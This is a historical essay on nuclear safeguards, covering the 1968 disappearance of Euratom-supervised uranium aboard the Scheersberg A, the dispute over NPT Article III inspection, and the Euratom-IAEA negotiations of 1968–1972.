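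The existing rules could have stopped the shipment at this point. Article 78 required a paint factory about to process uranium to declare its technical characteristics. If the supply officials had asked their safeguards colleagues for SAICA's declaration, someone would have had to explain how a company with no known experience of uranium was going to handle 560 drums of it. The Commission had the necessary powers, but its supply and safeguards staff did not combine what they knew.

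The Liberian-flagged freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp on 17 November with the drums, which were labelled "plumbat" (a lead compound). It never called at Genoa. On 2 December it docked at Iskenderun, Turkey, riding high in the water and without the uranium. According to Time, Asmara had told SAICA a few days after the ship sailed that it was lost, and that SAICA could keep the $12,000 advance it had received for equipment.

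### When Euratom noticed, and what it could do

Time reported that Euratom officials made a routine check with SAICA about two months after the ship sailed and learned that the uranium had not arrived. Some of their letters to SAICA seem to have gone unanswered, which they blamed on the Italian post, and it was perhaps seven months before they were sure the uranium was gone.

The best defence of Euratom's system is that it detected the loss, and this is a strong argument. The books showed a shipment with no matching receipt, an official followed it up, and the answer exposed the loss. Even if the slower version of events is correct, Euratom met the one-year deadline that the IAEA now sets itself for natural uranium. In 1968 the IAEA would have had no right to ask about the cargo at all. Even under the agency's 1971 model agreement, full accounting begins only after yellowcake has been purified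 further.

But the discovery depended on SAICA's honesty. If someone in Milan had confirmed delivery, the records at both ends would have matched, and Euratom would have needed to send an inspector to look for the drums. Safeguards are also supposed to deter diversion by making early discovery likely, but the uranium had been gone for weeks by the time the question reached SAICA. Whoever took it needed the scheme to work only once and had prepared for discovery by using a front company and a ship whose owner was little more than a postal address in Liberia.

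After that, Euratom could do very little. Its treaty powers applied in the territories of the member states, and the uranium was almost certainly no longer there. It could not usefully threaten to withdraw Asmara's nuclear material, since the firm had none. When the head of Euratom's safeguards division questioned the firm, it reportedly replied that it had bought the uranium for a client, and its lawyers refused to name the client, citing commercial confidence. Article 81 seemed to entitle inspectors to that information, since it gave them access to people who dealt with nuclear material and to the data they held, but inspectors could not search offices for a hidden client or arrest anyone. Time magazine blamed the agency's lack of police powers for slowing the search. After a few months Euratom turned to the security services of Western governments, and the West German inquiry stopped abruptly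 soon after it began in 1969.

### Who took the uranium

European Community officials confirmed in 1977 that the cargo had disappeared. In *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission*, Brunner (1977) replied on 10 May to a question in the European Parliament about "the disappearance of 200 tonnes of natural uranium". The Community's investigators found evidence against a hijacking and concluded that the company behind the shipment knew the uranium would never reach Italy.

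The case against Israel is strong but circumstantial. The ship belonged to Biscayne Traders, a company registered in Liberia in August 1968, a few weeks before it bought the vessel. Corporate documents cited by Time show that Dan Ert was the company's president for more than a year. Ert admitted in 1973 that he was an Israeli intelligence agent. He reportedly also told the Norwegian police, who had arrested him over a killing, that the ship carried the uranium to Israel, but he later denied confessing. He appears to have become president only after the voyage, so even if he did confess, his knowledge may have been second-hand.

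The evidence for other parts of the story is weaker. In the usual account, the crew transferred the drums to an Israeli vessel at sea somewhere between Cyprus and Turkey. This fits the dates and the empty hold, but no participant has publicly confirmed it. Time relied on unnamed sources for its claim that the West German government had agreed to let Israel disguise the purchase as a private deal in return for access to an Israeli method of separating uranium isotopes. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this. Israel's atomic energy department denied any connection with the disappearance, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's 1977 article *Senate Committee May Probe Missing Cargo of Uranium*.

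The allegation about Bonn matters more for judging Euratom than where the ship unloaded. If Israeli agents deceived everyone, the loss was a failure to check a suspicious buyer, and better coordination might have prevented it. If a member government helped them, the case is what critics of self-inspection feared, because Euratom had to rely on that same government's police to investigate. The abrupt end of the German inquiry is consistent with official involvement, but investigators may also have run out of leads, or Bonn may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Israel.

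### Eight years of silence

The members of the Commission reportedly discussed the affair in secret at the end of 1969 and closed the file. They most likely did so out of embarrassment, because the Commission would have had to explain how a firm with no record in the uranium trade had obtained 200 tons under the Commission's supervision. Euratom was also about to negotiate with the IAEA over how far the agency should trust Euratom's inspectors. No available document shows that this influenced the decision, but officials almost certainly knew the timing was awkward.

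Several governments also knew and kept quiet. An unnamed CIA official told reporters in 1977 that his agency had known the ship vanished, but "that was the end of it for us", because neither the ship nor the cargo was American. The State Department took the same position and referred questions to Euratom. This was correct under the 1958 agreement, but it shows how narrow the American interest in Euratom's performance had become, since a loss of this size was evidence about how well the system worked, whoever had supplied the uranium.

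Paul Leventhal, a former counsel to a US Senate committee, disclosed the loss at a conference in Salzburg in the spring of 1977, four years after the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. He said that the shipment had been under Euratom safeguards and that nobody had reported the diversion publicly. The first accounts were unreliable. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, for example, wrongly reported that the cargo weighed 20 tons and that the ship sailed under a West German flag.

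## 1965–1968: The dispute over inspectors in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A dispute over inspectors held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty for most of a year. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled nearly everything else, but not who would check that countries without nuclear weapons kept their promise not to build them. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to do this everywhere, while Euratom's members already had their own inspectors. In January 1968 the superpowers agreed on wording that would bring IAEA inspectors into Euratom's plants. The *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp ten months later, so governments had argued over how far to trust Euratom's inspectors before the system's worst known failure happened.

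### Why inspection came last

Governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation committee co-chaired by an American and a Soviet delegate. Until late 1966 the main dispute was about West Germany's access to American weapons. The United States wanted to keep open the possibility of a nuclear force shared by NATO members, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to forbid it. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who later worked on the inspection article, dates the confidential negotiations to the autumn of 1966 in his history of the talks, *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). The Americans were then backing away from the shared force.

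The first drafts of the treaty gave inspection little attention. The American draft of August 1965 had only a weak article, under which all parties would "cooperate in facilitating" the use of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". The word "equivalent" allowed Euratom's members to argue that Euratom's own inspectors already met the requirement. The Soviet draft of September 1965 did not mention inspection.

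The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) ran the talks for Washington and kept a secret history of them, now public as the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). It records that William Foster, the agency's director, first proposed compulsory inspection for countries without nuclear weapons. Allied governments expected those countries to reject this as discriminatory, and the American delegation fell back on the vaguer wording. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was "dismayed".

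Early in 1966 the United States tried again to strengthen the treaty's inspection article. Italy objected that compulsory inspection was unfair to countries without weapons. Canada thought the nuclear powers should accept inspection too, but Britain refused because inspectors might learn about its weapons programme. Washington could not satisfy all three and dropped the attempt. George Bunn, ACDA's chief lawyer, later recalled in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that the next American draft, in 1966, had no inspection article. But ACDA's own history describes only amendments to other articles that March, which would have left the 1965 wording in place.

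The US government took up the question of inspection again in January 1967. Officials feared that the Senate might reject a treaty without inspection, and they saw the treaty as the last chance to get worldwide coverage before many countries had large amounts of plutonium. Their new draft required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities "as soon as practicable", and it dropped the word "equivalent". This made a clash with Euratom unavoidable. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties that left Article III, on inspection, blank.

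### What the governments wanted

The Soviet Union wanted a single system with no special status for Euratom. *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a US intelligence note, reported that in April 1967 Moscow was insisting that the treaty's safeguards article name only the IAEA. Moscow was chiefly worried about West Germany and regarded Euratom's work as self-inspection. The later part of the ACDA history, which the U.S. Department of State also released in 2018, describes a meeting that November at which Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the American ambassador that he disliked verification "en famille". He expected the IAEA to end up checking only Euratom's papers, and pointed out that Washington had rejected similar checks on military budget cuts. The ambassador replied that several countries took part in Euratom's inspections,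 whereas each government would have checked its own budget. Gromyko's complaint about paper checks was fair, but the Soviet Union had only recently begun to support safeguards and still refused any inspection of its own plants.

Among other objections, West Germany feared industrial espionage, since IAEA teams might include East Europeans who would learn how German reactors and fuel plants worked. Foster answered that a host government could object to an inspector's nationality. This addressed the concern about Soviet inspectors, but not about inspectors from other countries whose firms competed with German ones. For the same reason, Bonn wanted the treaty to cover nuclear material rather than "facilities". An inspector who tracks uranium needs to see it only at certain points, while one who inspects a whole plant can learn how it is built. Japan, which was outside Euratom, made the same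 complaint.

The West German government also objected to the unequal burden. German plants would have inspectors from both Euratom and the IAEA, French plants would have only Euratom's, and Soviet plants would have none. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, told Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, that his government would not accept "double controls". On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, apart from those with direct significance for national security, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. Brandt welcomed Johnson's announcement. But France made no such offer, so German companies would still face more inspection than their French competitors.

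Bunn thought that West Germany and Italy were also unsure about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons in the future, and there is some evidence for this. In 1965 the German foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, had said his country would give up that right only in return for a shared NATO force or something similar. In October 1967 the science minister and a senior defence official reportedly advised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to sink the treaty, before Brandt persuaded him to take a more moderate line. That December ACDA wrote that most of its difficulties with the allies came from the articles banning weapons and their unlimited duration, rather than from the inspection article. Some German officials were probably using inspection to attack a treaty they disliked for other reasons. This is less likely to be true of Brandt, who had already dropped the demand that the nuclear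 powers accept the same inspections.

**Italy** made similar objections, more angrily. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in its foreign ministry, told the Americans that Moscow wanted to destroy the European Community. He also said that the Italian constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return, and he predicted that nuclear investment would move to France. His American hosts doubted this. In 1965, Italy had shown its reluctance to renounce nuclear weapons permanently by proposing a moratorium, after which countries would regain their freedom of action.

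**The Benelux states** wanted the treaty and were willing to accept some IAEA inspection. The Dutch said they would sign if a few points were cleared up, above all Euratom's right to negotiate the terms of inspection with the IAEA. Belgium worried more about its supply of American fuel.

President de Gaulle had left the French seat at the Geneva talks empty and did not intend to sign the treaty, but France could still block its partners. In September 1967 Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, told the American ambassador that Euratom could not act without France and that France would not take part. If France had held to this position, the other five members could not have negotiated with the IAEA through Euratom. At about the same time, however, a French official in Vienna said that France would not object once the treaty had been signed. West Germany also feared that France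 would use the dispute to escape Euratom's inspections. Its ambassador in Washington warned that France would probably stop cooperating with partners that admitted IAEA inspectors, which would reduce Euratom to a loose research organisation.

The Commission in Brussels, which had taken over Euratom's inspectors that summer, feared that the IAEA would duplicate their work and eventually absorb it. In a memo of 13 September on the latest Soviet draft, the European Commission (1967) noted that the American and Soviet positions were converging. It told the member governments that the Community could negotiate with the IAEA but could not accept closer checks than the United States made on the fuel it supplied. That meant hardly any checks, because the AEC had concluded the same year that it could not tell whether Euratom's safeguards worked. ACDA saw "virtually no chance" of agreement on that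 basis. The first English version also mistranslated the Commission's statement that it could not conclude *n'importe quel accord* ("just any agreement") with the IAEA as a refusal to conclude any agreement at all. The American delegation in Geneva pointed out the mistake the same day.

Britain was not yet in the Community and mostly supported the Americans. Its ambassador to NATO saw an advantage in vague wording, because Moscow might tolerate an interpretation that it would never accept in the text. He added that Euratom's potential friends had a majority on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

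The US government was divided. ACDA wanted a treaty quickly, before other countries could add many amendments. The AEC and Congress wanted real inspection. The State Department's European bureau and the ambassador in Bonn worried more about damaging relations with West Germany. Johnson and Rusk had assured the Germans that Washington would consult them, so American negotiators repeatedly had to wait for Euratom's members to agree.

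### Bookkeepers and auditors

According to Bunn, ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, proposed keeping both inspectorates and compared the arrangement to the way a company's accounts are checked. Euratom's inspectors would do the routine work all year, like a firm's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's would test the reliability of that work from time to time, like outside accountants. Euratom would survive, and other countries would have an independent check on its results. When the Americans suggested this to experts from the Euratom countries, some were interested and others opposed it.

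The comparison to an auditor left open the most important question: how much the auditor could examine for itself. An auditor cannot find an empty plutonium can by reading the ledger alone. Choosing some cans and measuring them would give it a good chance of finding the empty one, but would require entering the plant, which West Germany and Italy were trying to prevent.

The United States refused to settle in advance how far the IAEA would duplicate Euratom's inspections. In October 1967 Robert Schaetzel, its envoy to the European Communities, gave the Commission a note on the subject, Schaetzel (1967), *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The version for NATO capitals predicted an arrangement somewhere between full duplication of Euratom's work and a "paper inspection" of its records. It also set out three principles: every party to the treaty must be able to have confidence in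 the safeguards; countries could negotiate with the IAEA together, and an organisation like Euratom could make the agreement; and the IAEA should use existing records and safeguards, provided that it could "satisfy itself" that no material was going to weapons.

The last principle restated the auditor idea, and the proviso gave the IAEA grounds to ask for more if Euratom's records did not satisfy it. The Germans disagreed, and Fisher read their note of 21 November as an attempt to keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom area altogether. He told Rusk that the United States could not defend this, because it would be telling the world that nuclear arms control had to stop where Western Europe began. Kiesinger soon indicated that a friendlier letter he had sent to Johnson superseded the note, so the German government may not have been eager to defend it either.

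### The draft that nobody had authorised

By August 1967 the formal talks were stuck, and two members of each delegation began to meet informally. Bunn led for the Americans, with instructions not to go beyond their existing position, which the Soviets had already rejected. He nevertheless wrote a new text, drawing on the recent treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America, the IAEA's inspection rules, earlier American drafts and the auditor idea. He and Timerbaev had also taken walks in the mountains near Geneva, where they discussed how the two inspectorates might work together.

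Bunn showed the draft to Foster but could not show it to Washington. The Soviet pair asked for changes, and the four men arrived at a version they thought their governments might accept. None of them had authority to agree to it, so the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet delegation draft, and the Soviets agreed to report it to Moscow as an American one. This hid the fact that the diplomats had disobeyed orders by writing the text, since receiving one from the other side was part of their job. Each government was also likely to see a text from the other side as a concession. Foster told Rusk privately what had really happened.

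On 1 September the head of the Soviet delegation, Alexei Roshchin, formally offered a compromise text. Countries without nuclear weapons would accept IAEA safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they kept to the treaty. They could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". ACDA saw "considerable movement" by Moscow and passed the text to the NATO allies as a Soviet proposal. Gromyko handed Rusk a slightly revised version on 25 September, so by then Moscow had adopted it.

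The U.S. Department of State history calls the text a Soviet compromise, citing the delegation's cables. But Bunn says the delegation wrote its reports to hide who had drafted the text, so the history's omission of his version is not evidence against it. His account calls for some caution because he was describing his own cleverness almost forty years later, though he says he relied more on declassified records than on memory. The history confirms that the informal meetings took place and that both sides were exchanging wording a few days before Roshchin's offer.

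The trick gave two governments a workable text that they had forbidden their delegates to write, but it did nothing to win over Euratom's members. The German ambassador to NATO acknowledged that the proposal was the first sign that the Soviet Union understood safeguards, but he called it more objectionable than the American draft, and Italy agreed with him.

### Who thought of "together with other States"?

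Bunn credits the phrase to Timerbaev. According to the official history, however, two other Soviet delegates, Antyasov and Shustov, said that Moscow would reject the word "multilateral" but would probably accept "individually or together with other states". Both accounts could be true, since Timerbaev could have suggested the idea on a walk and his colleagues could have raised it at the negotiating table. Bunn's testimony is more persuasive because he claims the draft as largely his own, yet credits the other side with its most useful words.

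A Soviet diplomat most likely wrote the phrase to express what the Europeans had asked for, although European accounts credit the Community's own members. Those members had insisted for months that Euratom must be able to negotiate for them, and the Benelux countries were discussing compromises with both superpowers that August. But their reaction to the phrase suggests that they did not write it. The Dutch wanted to add "under multilateral arrangements" to make it clearer. The Germans said that it did not cover Euratom at all, because Euratom was a supranational body and not just several states acting together.

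The phrase worked because it did not mention Euratom. Roshchin warned the Americans on 22 September that any attempt to add the name would endanger the whole project. Moscow had denounced Euratom for years, and naming it in the treaty would have given it official standing. The neutral wording allowed any group of countries to approach the IAEA jointly, and the negotiators in Geneva knew that the Euratom countries would do so.

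That left the German objection about supranational bodies. The Americans dealt with it by promising to state publicly that the IAEA could make an agreement with "another international organization" whose members included the countries concerned. They showed the statement to the Soviets beforehand, and the Soviets did not dispute it. Foster also argued that if Moscow wanted the IAEA to cover the civil plants of Euratom's members, someone would have to negotiate with Euratom. Euratom legally owned the plutonium and enriched uranium in those plants, and in four facilities even the host country's officials needed its consent to inspect.

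### The two-year clock

Article III(4), which contains the phrase, also sets deadlines. Countries must start negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force. A country that ratifies after those 180 days must start no later than the day it deposits its ratification. The agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

Roshchin said the period of about two years came from the Latin American treaty. The Soviet delegates had at first been authorised to offer only eighteen months in all. The Americans had asked for three years and Italy for five.

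Euratom's governments called the deadline a "guillotine". They feared that the IAEA could let the time run out, after which its ordinary safeguards would apply automatically and Euratom would lose the special role it was negotiating for. On this reading, the deadline put more pressure on Euratom because it had more to lose if there was no agreement.

They also feared losing their supply of nuclear fuel. Article III(2) forbids parties to supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under the safeguards that the treaty requires. If the deadline passed without a verification agreement, the United States might have to stop deliveries to its allies, even though its supply agreement with Euratom ran until 1995. Belgium asked more than once what would happen in that case. Britain replied that supplies could continue after the deadline if the buyer was still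 negotiating in good faith. The United States would say only that failure was a "largely theoretical possibility". A firm promise of fuel would have weakened Euratom's incentive to reach an agreement, but without that promise Belgium risked losing its supply.

The guillotine clause was weaker than it looked, because the article sets a date but does not say what happens if a country misses it. The Americans told their allies that the IAEA could not apply safeguards in the Euratom countries until the two organisations had reached an agreement. British officials even thought that the earlier American draft contained a guillotine and the Soviet one did not. The Germans answered that their real problem was the obligation to accept IAEA safeguards, whatever the date.

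Euratom's members had better protection because the deadline bound only countries that had ratified. They could sign the treaty, start talks with the IAEA and withhold ratification until they liked the result. The Benelux countries were already considering this in October 1967, and Fisher thought it legally sound, though he did not want to recommend it to Bonn himself. American officials believed that Moscow would not complete its own ratification until West Germany had ratified, so delay would hurt the Soviet Union at least as much as Euratom. The five later used this advantage in their bargaining with the IAEA.

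### The last sentence

On 24 October the foreign ministers of the five agreed on what they needed, and their experts completed the wording three days later. They asked for five things:

- safeguards on nuclear material, not on facilities
- an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA as the basis for inspection in their countries
- IAEA verification of Euratom's safeguards as the principle of that agreement
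- no interruption of supplies while the two organisations negotiated
- nothing in the article, such as a time limit, that would weaken Euratom's position in the talks

West Germany and its partners could not agree on a text. West Germany offered a draft, but the others did not support it, and Italy refused to accept any common draft, so the Americans had to write the text themselves.

Their draft of 2 November dropped a Soviet sentence that extended inspection to facilities. It also changed the opening sentence so that countries would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, wording Britain had suggested, instead of "IAEA safeguards". The agreement was to be "in accordance with" the IAEA's Statute and safeguards system. Roshchin could accept everything except this opening sentence. On 9 November he proposed reordering its words so that the safeguards, rather than the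 agreement, had to be in accordance with the IAEA's system.

The British thought one extra comma would remove the difference, but John Leddy, who headed the State Department's European bureau, thought the difference mattered. If the IAEA's system governed the agreement, negotiators could still give Euratom's inspectors a special role, but if it governed the safeguards themselves, Euratom might have to accept the standard system unchanged. Foster wanted to accept Roshchin's offer, pointing out that only one Euratom member, West Germany, had suggested dropping the words "IAEA safeguards" and that the Dutch had been willing to keep them. Rusk sided with Leddy and appealed to Gromyko, who accused the Euratom countries of trying to blackmail the Soviet Union.

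By 6 December West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the American wording. The Dutch preferred a British version but could live with the American one, and Italy would not support any version. Some American officials now wanted to give up, and one proposed replacing the article with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that inspectors would see only declared plants, and that a country that wanted a bomb could build one in secret or leave the treaty. ACDA replied that rivals such as Egypt and Israel would not trust each other's promises without inspection, and that such suspicion was itself a reason countries sought weapons. Later cases showed that the official was right about secret plants, but this was an argument for wider inspection.

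The deadlock ended in three days. On 15 January 1968 Roshchin offered to accept the American sentence if Washington would state formally that the result could only be IAEA safeguards. The Americans would not use those words, but offered to say that any agreement must "enable the IAEA to carry out its responsibility" of assuring others that nobody was diverting material. Roshchin also suggested a statement that IAEA control would apply once the two years were up. Fisher answered that Euratom's system would remain, and Roshchin said he did not object to independent systems continuing. On the morning of 18 January he reported that Moscow agreed, and that afternoon the two delegations presented identical texts of the complete treaty.

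American officials thought that Moscow had given way because the treaty was running out of time. Countries without nuclear weapons planned a conference for August, where they might make demands that neither superpower could accept. The officials also believed that China's bomb and the 1967 war in the Middle East had made Soviet leaders worry about the spread of nuclear weapons in general, and not only about Germany. These were outsiders' guesses about Soviet motives. The concession was smaller than it looked, because Moscow had given up the words "IAEA safeguards" in return for a public American statement that the IAEA must be able to give its own assurance.

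The two delegations then explained the article differently. Roshchin spoke of control by the IAEA and did not mention Euratom. Fisher said that the IAEA could make an agreement with another organisation and should use existing safeguards. Both descriptions fit the text because it did not specify how many IAEA inspectors would enter Euratom's plants or what they could do there.

Jean Rey, the Commission's president, told the Americans in February that the new draft was a great improvement and that Euratom could not approve a treaty that would end its own inspections. On 29 February the Commission asked the member governments for permission to begin informal contacts with the IAEA. France objected that the treaty concerned only the countries interested in it. The Dutch officially objected that the request was premature, but according to the U.S. Department of State history, they feared that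 the Commission would take the German side and ask that the IAEA only check Euratom's papers.

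## 1968–1973: Five states withhold ratification and bargain with the IAEA

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, while governments still disagreed about what IAEA inspectors could do in Euratom's plants. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed it but withheld ratification until they had acceptable terms. This gave them influence in 1970–71, when an IAEA committee wrote the model inspection agreement for all non-nuclear-weapon states, and again in 1971–72, when Euratom negotiated its own version.

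### Signing without ratifying

Luxembourg signed the treaty on 14 August 1968, Belgium and the Netherlands on 20 August, Italy on 28 January 1969 and West Germany on 28 November 1969. Secondary accounts tend to merge these dates. Bunn has all five signing on the opening day, and Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an IAEA official's guide to the 1973 text, puts all five in 1969. The actual dates show that the five states were not equally enthusiastic. The Benelux states signed within eight weeks of the treaty's opening for signature, while West Germany waited almost seventeen months, until Willy Brandt, who had defended the treaty as foreign minister, had been chancellor for five weeks.

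Signing placed few obligations on the five states. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, but its deadline of about two years for inspection agreements did not bind countries that had not ratified it.

West Germany set out its conditions for ratifying in a statement printed in the United Nations' *Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires* (1970). It did not intend to ratify before Euratom and the IAEA had an agreement that met them "both in form and substance". The IAEA was to verify Euratom's safeguards without disturbing the Community's other tasks. Safeguards were to cover only nuclear material, and only at "certain strategic points". Their cost was not to fall unfairly on countries without nuclear weapons, and each party was to decide for itself which equipment came under the treaty's export rules.

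West Germany also required the result to be compatible with the Euratom Treaty. This condition had legal force because Article 103 of the treaty bars a member from concluding an agreement that obstructs Euratom's work until it has met the Commission's objections or complied with a court ruling. Even a Dutch government eager to ratify would have had to resolve any such objections first.

Italy expressed only "the hope" that the two organisations would reach an agreement based on verification. The 1973 agreement does not reflect this difference. In a recital reproduced by Law Insider, the parties note that all the states that were Community members when they signed had made known at the time that a verification agreement was needed.

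The threat to stay out was serious because the treaty would have achieved much less without these countries. Moscow feared a West German bomb more than any other. Fischer reports that when the agreement was ready in 1973, IAEA Director General Sigvard Eklund said it would put more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under the treaty's safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Fifth General Report on the Activities of the Communities* (1972), 380 installations, some of them French, were sending Euratom monthly returns in 1971. They held about 1,500 kg of plutonium, nearly two hundred times the IAEA's significant quantity.

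The five had less leverage over the Soviet Union than American officials had expected, because Moscow did not wait for West Germany to ratify. It completed its own ratification on 5 March 1970, three months after West Germany signed.

The one real risk of withholding ratification was losing American nuclear fuel, because the treaty restricted supplies to countries without the required safeguards. West Germany and Italy declared when they signed that existing supply contracts would remain valid until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement. These declarations could not bind the United States, but it did not challenge them. In 1971 Euratom's members signed new contracts for American enriched uranium, and the Commission was negotiating to raise the ceiling of 215 tons of uranium-235. The United States had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium but was evidently not using it to hurry its allies.

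### Instruments at fixed points

The phrase "strategic points" came from West German engineering as well as diplomacy. At the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, the reactor physicist Wolf Häfele and his colleagues worked on ways to track nuclear material through a plant without giving inspectors unrestricted access. Euratom took part in a safeguards research programme with the company that ran the centre and with Belgian, Italian and Dutch institutes.

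The idea was to treat the plant as a closed box. Inspectors would study the design and identify the few places that all nuclear material must pass, such as the receiving bay, the exit and perhaps one transfer point between them. They would install scales, flow meters or radiation detectors there and put seals or cameras on the other openings. If 1,000 kg of uranium went into a fuel factory and 998 kg came out as fuel and scrap, the inspector would have to account for the missing 2 kg but would not need to know how the furnaces worked. Instruments would do much of the routine work, so fewer foreigners would walk through the process halls and the firm's methods would stay secret.

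This method was a serious answer to the problem of industrial espionage, but it depended on nuclear material leaving the plant only through declared exits. Inspectors confined to those exits cannot find an undeclared one, and the method's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the measurements.

The instruments were not ready either. In 1971 the Commission reported good results from trials at plants making highly enriched fuel, where the devices measured material without destroying a sample, but it was only beginning to use them elsewhere. Two years later Fischer wrote that many measurements still required removing some of the material. So in practice the idea did more to restrict where inspectors went than to replace them.

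The treaty endorsed the principle cautiously. In the preamble, the parties support research into safeguarding the flow of material with instruments at strategic points, and Article III requires safeguards to respect that principle. West Germany made the principle a condition of ratification.

### The model agreement of 1971

In 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee, open to all the agency's members, to decide what inspection under the treaty should involve. The committee produced more than a hundred standard provisions, which the Board approved in 1971. The IAEA published them as INFCIRC/153, and its staff called them the "Blue Book". Euratom was not a member of the IAEA, so the five states had to argue for general rules that Euratom could later use.

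According to Bunn, withholding ratification gave the five states enough bargaining power to protect Euratom's position in the committee. The text supports his view, since it includes, in some form, most of what West Germany had asked for in November 1969.

The IAEA's Statute provides for access to all places at all times, but under the model, inspectors on routine visits may see only a plant's records and its agreed strategic points. These are locations, chosen when the IAEA examines the plant's design, where inspectors can obtain and verify the information they need. Together, the points must provide all the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards.

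**Inspection days.** The model caps routine inspection. One inspector at a plant for up to eight hours counts as one day. A reactor may receive at most 50 days a year. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is

maximum days per year = 30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. The cap for such a plant is never lower than 450 days. A plant that processes 400 kg of plutonium a year may therefore receive 600 days, and one that processes 1,600 kg may receive 1,200. Four times the plutonium brings only twice the inspection. There is some statistical sense in this, because a random sample need not grow as fast as the stock. But the absolute measurement error does tend to grow with the stock, so the largest plants, which are already the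 hardest to check, get the least inspection per kilogram.

The model agreement requires every state to keep its own system of accounting and control, and the IAEA must take "due account" of how effective that system is. One criterion for setting the number of inspection days is whether plant operators are "functionally independent" of the people who check them. The five had obtained wording that favors Euratom without naming it. Fischer explains that it required the IAEA to consider how far Euratom's inspectors could verify the operators' accounts impartially.

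The IAEA must protect any commercial secrets it learns. A state can ask IAEA inspectors to read sensitive designs on the state's own premises instead of sending copies to Vienna. It can also ask for a separate material balance area around a secret process step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that step without seeing inside, as with the Karlsruhe box but on a smaller scale.

The five states did not get everything they wanted. The model agreement requires the IAEA's verification to include "independent measurements and observations", so the agency cannot inspect Euratom's paperwork alone. It also allows special inspections beyond the agreed points when the agency cannot otherwise do its job.

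Other countries also shaped the result. When Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970, it too asked for inspection at strategic points, the fullest use of national control systems and protection against leaks of industrial secrets. Australia insisted that inspection should not burden research or trade. Both countries would probably have pressed for similar clauses even without Euratom. The five added the weight of a large share of the world's civil nuclear industry and an open refusal to ratify. The allowance for an independent control system suited Euratom better than anyone else.

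### The Community's mandate and France

Before the Commission could negotiate, it needed directives from the Council of Ministers, in which France sat with the five. Sources disagree on when the Council issued them. A reprint by the American Society of International Law, *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973), gives 20 December 1971, but the talks had opened in November. The Wilson Center's *Note to the Executive Management of Foreign Affairs on Euratom Verification Agreement* (1971) is dated 20 September and already includes the directives, so the Commission had its mandate about two months before the talks began. "December" may be a mistake for "September", as the day is the same, though the Council could also have issued further instructions after the first round.

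The Commission received its mandate more than three and a half years after its first request for informal contacts. Some of the delay made sense, because West Germany did not sign the treaty until late 1969 and Euratom had little reason to negotiate before it knew what the model agreement would contain.

France would not sign the treaty and was not a party to the talks, but it helped decide what the Commission could offer and had a vote on the result. Although the other five could legally outvote it, governments had avoided outvoting a member on anything it called a vital interest since a dispute in 1966.

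Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French atomic official, later wrote in an article for the IAEA that the treaty hardly troubled France, which, like the other nuclear powers, did not want their number to grow. A US telegram from the earlier dispute over Article III, catalogued as *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), records the French ambassador's assurance that France did not object to others signing but would not accept IAEA safeguards on its own plants. He was vague about Euratom's property on French soil, an awkward question because the Community formally owned all the civil plutonium in France.

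In February 1972, during the talks, the French were hinting that they might make new difficulties for their partners, according to *IAEA-EURATOM* (1972), an item in the CIA's intelligence bulletin. They argued, reasonably, that if the IAEA imposed sanctions on Euratom as a community, France might suffer for a breach of an agreement it had not signed. They also said they had trouble with Euratom's position on how the IAEA would police international transfers of nuclear material. They were probably concerned about trade within the Community, since German fuel sent to France would stay under Euratom's inspectors but leave the territory that the IAEA was to inspect.

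The CIA wrote that Paris "professes" to have this trouble, so its analysts evidently suspected another motive. France had a commercial interest in having its German competitors inspected more heavily. But it also needed Euratom to survive, and it did not stop the Council from approving the text.

### Seven rounds

The two organisations began negotiating in November 1971 and needed seven rounds. When the third began, on 22 February 1972, the CIA doubted that they would agree soon. The treaty's first parties were due to have their inspection agreements in force only weeks later.

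Euratom wanted the IAEA to routinely verify Euratom's records and stay out of the plants. West German industrialists pressed hardest for this, arguing that stricter inspection would put them at a disadvantage against firms in countries such as France. But the IAEA needed to reach its own conclusion. The model agreement requires it to state how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant and how accurate that figure is, which it could not honestly do by copying Euratom's numbers.

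Other governments limited the concessions the IAEA could make to Euratom. Japan had made its ratification conditional on terms no more onerous than Euratom's, so it was likely to demand any concession Euratom received. The Soviet Union had kept quiet about safeguards for some time, but the CIA expected it to resist too privileged a position for Euratom.

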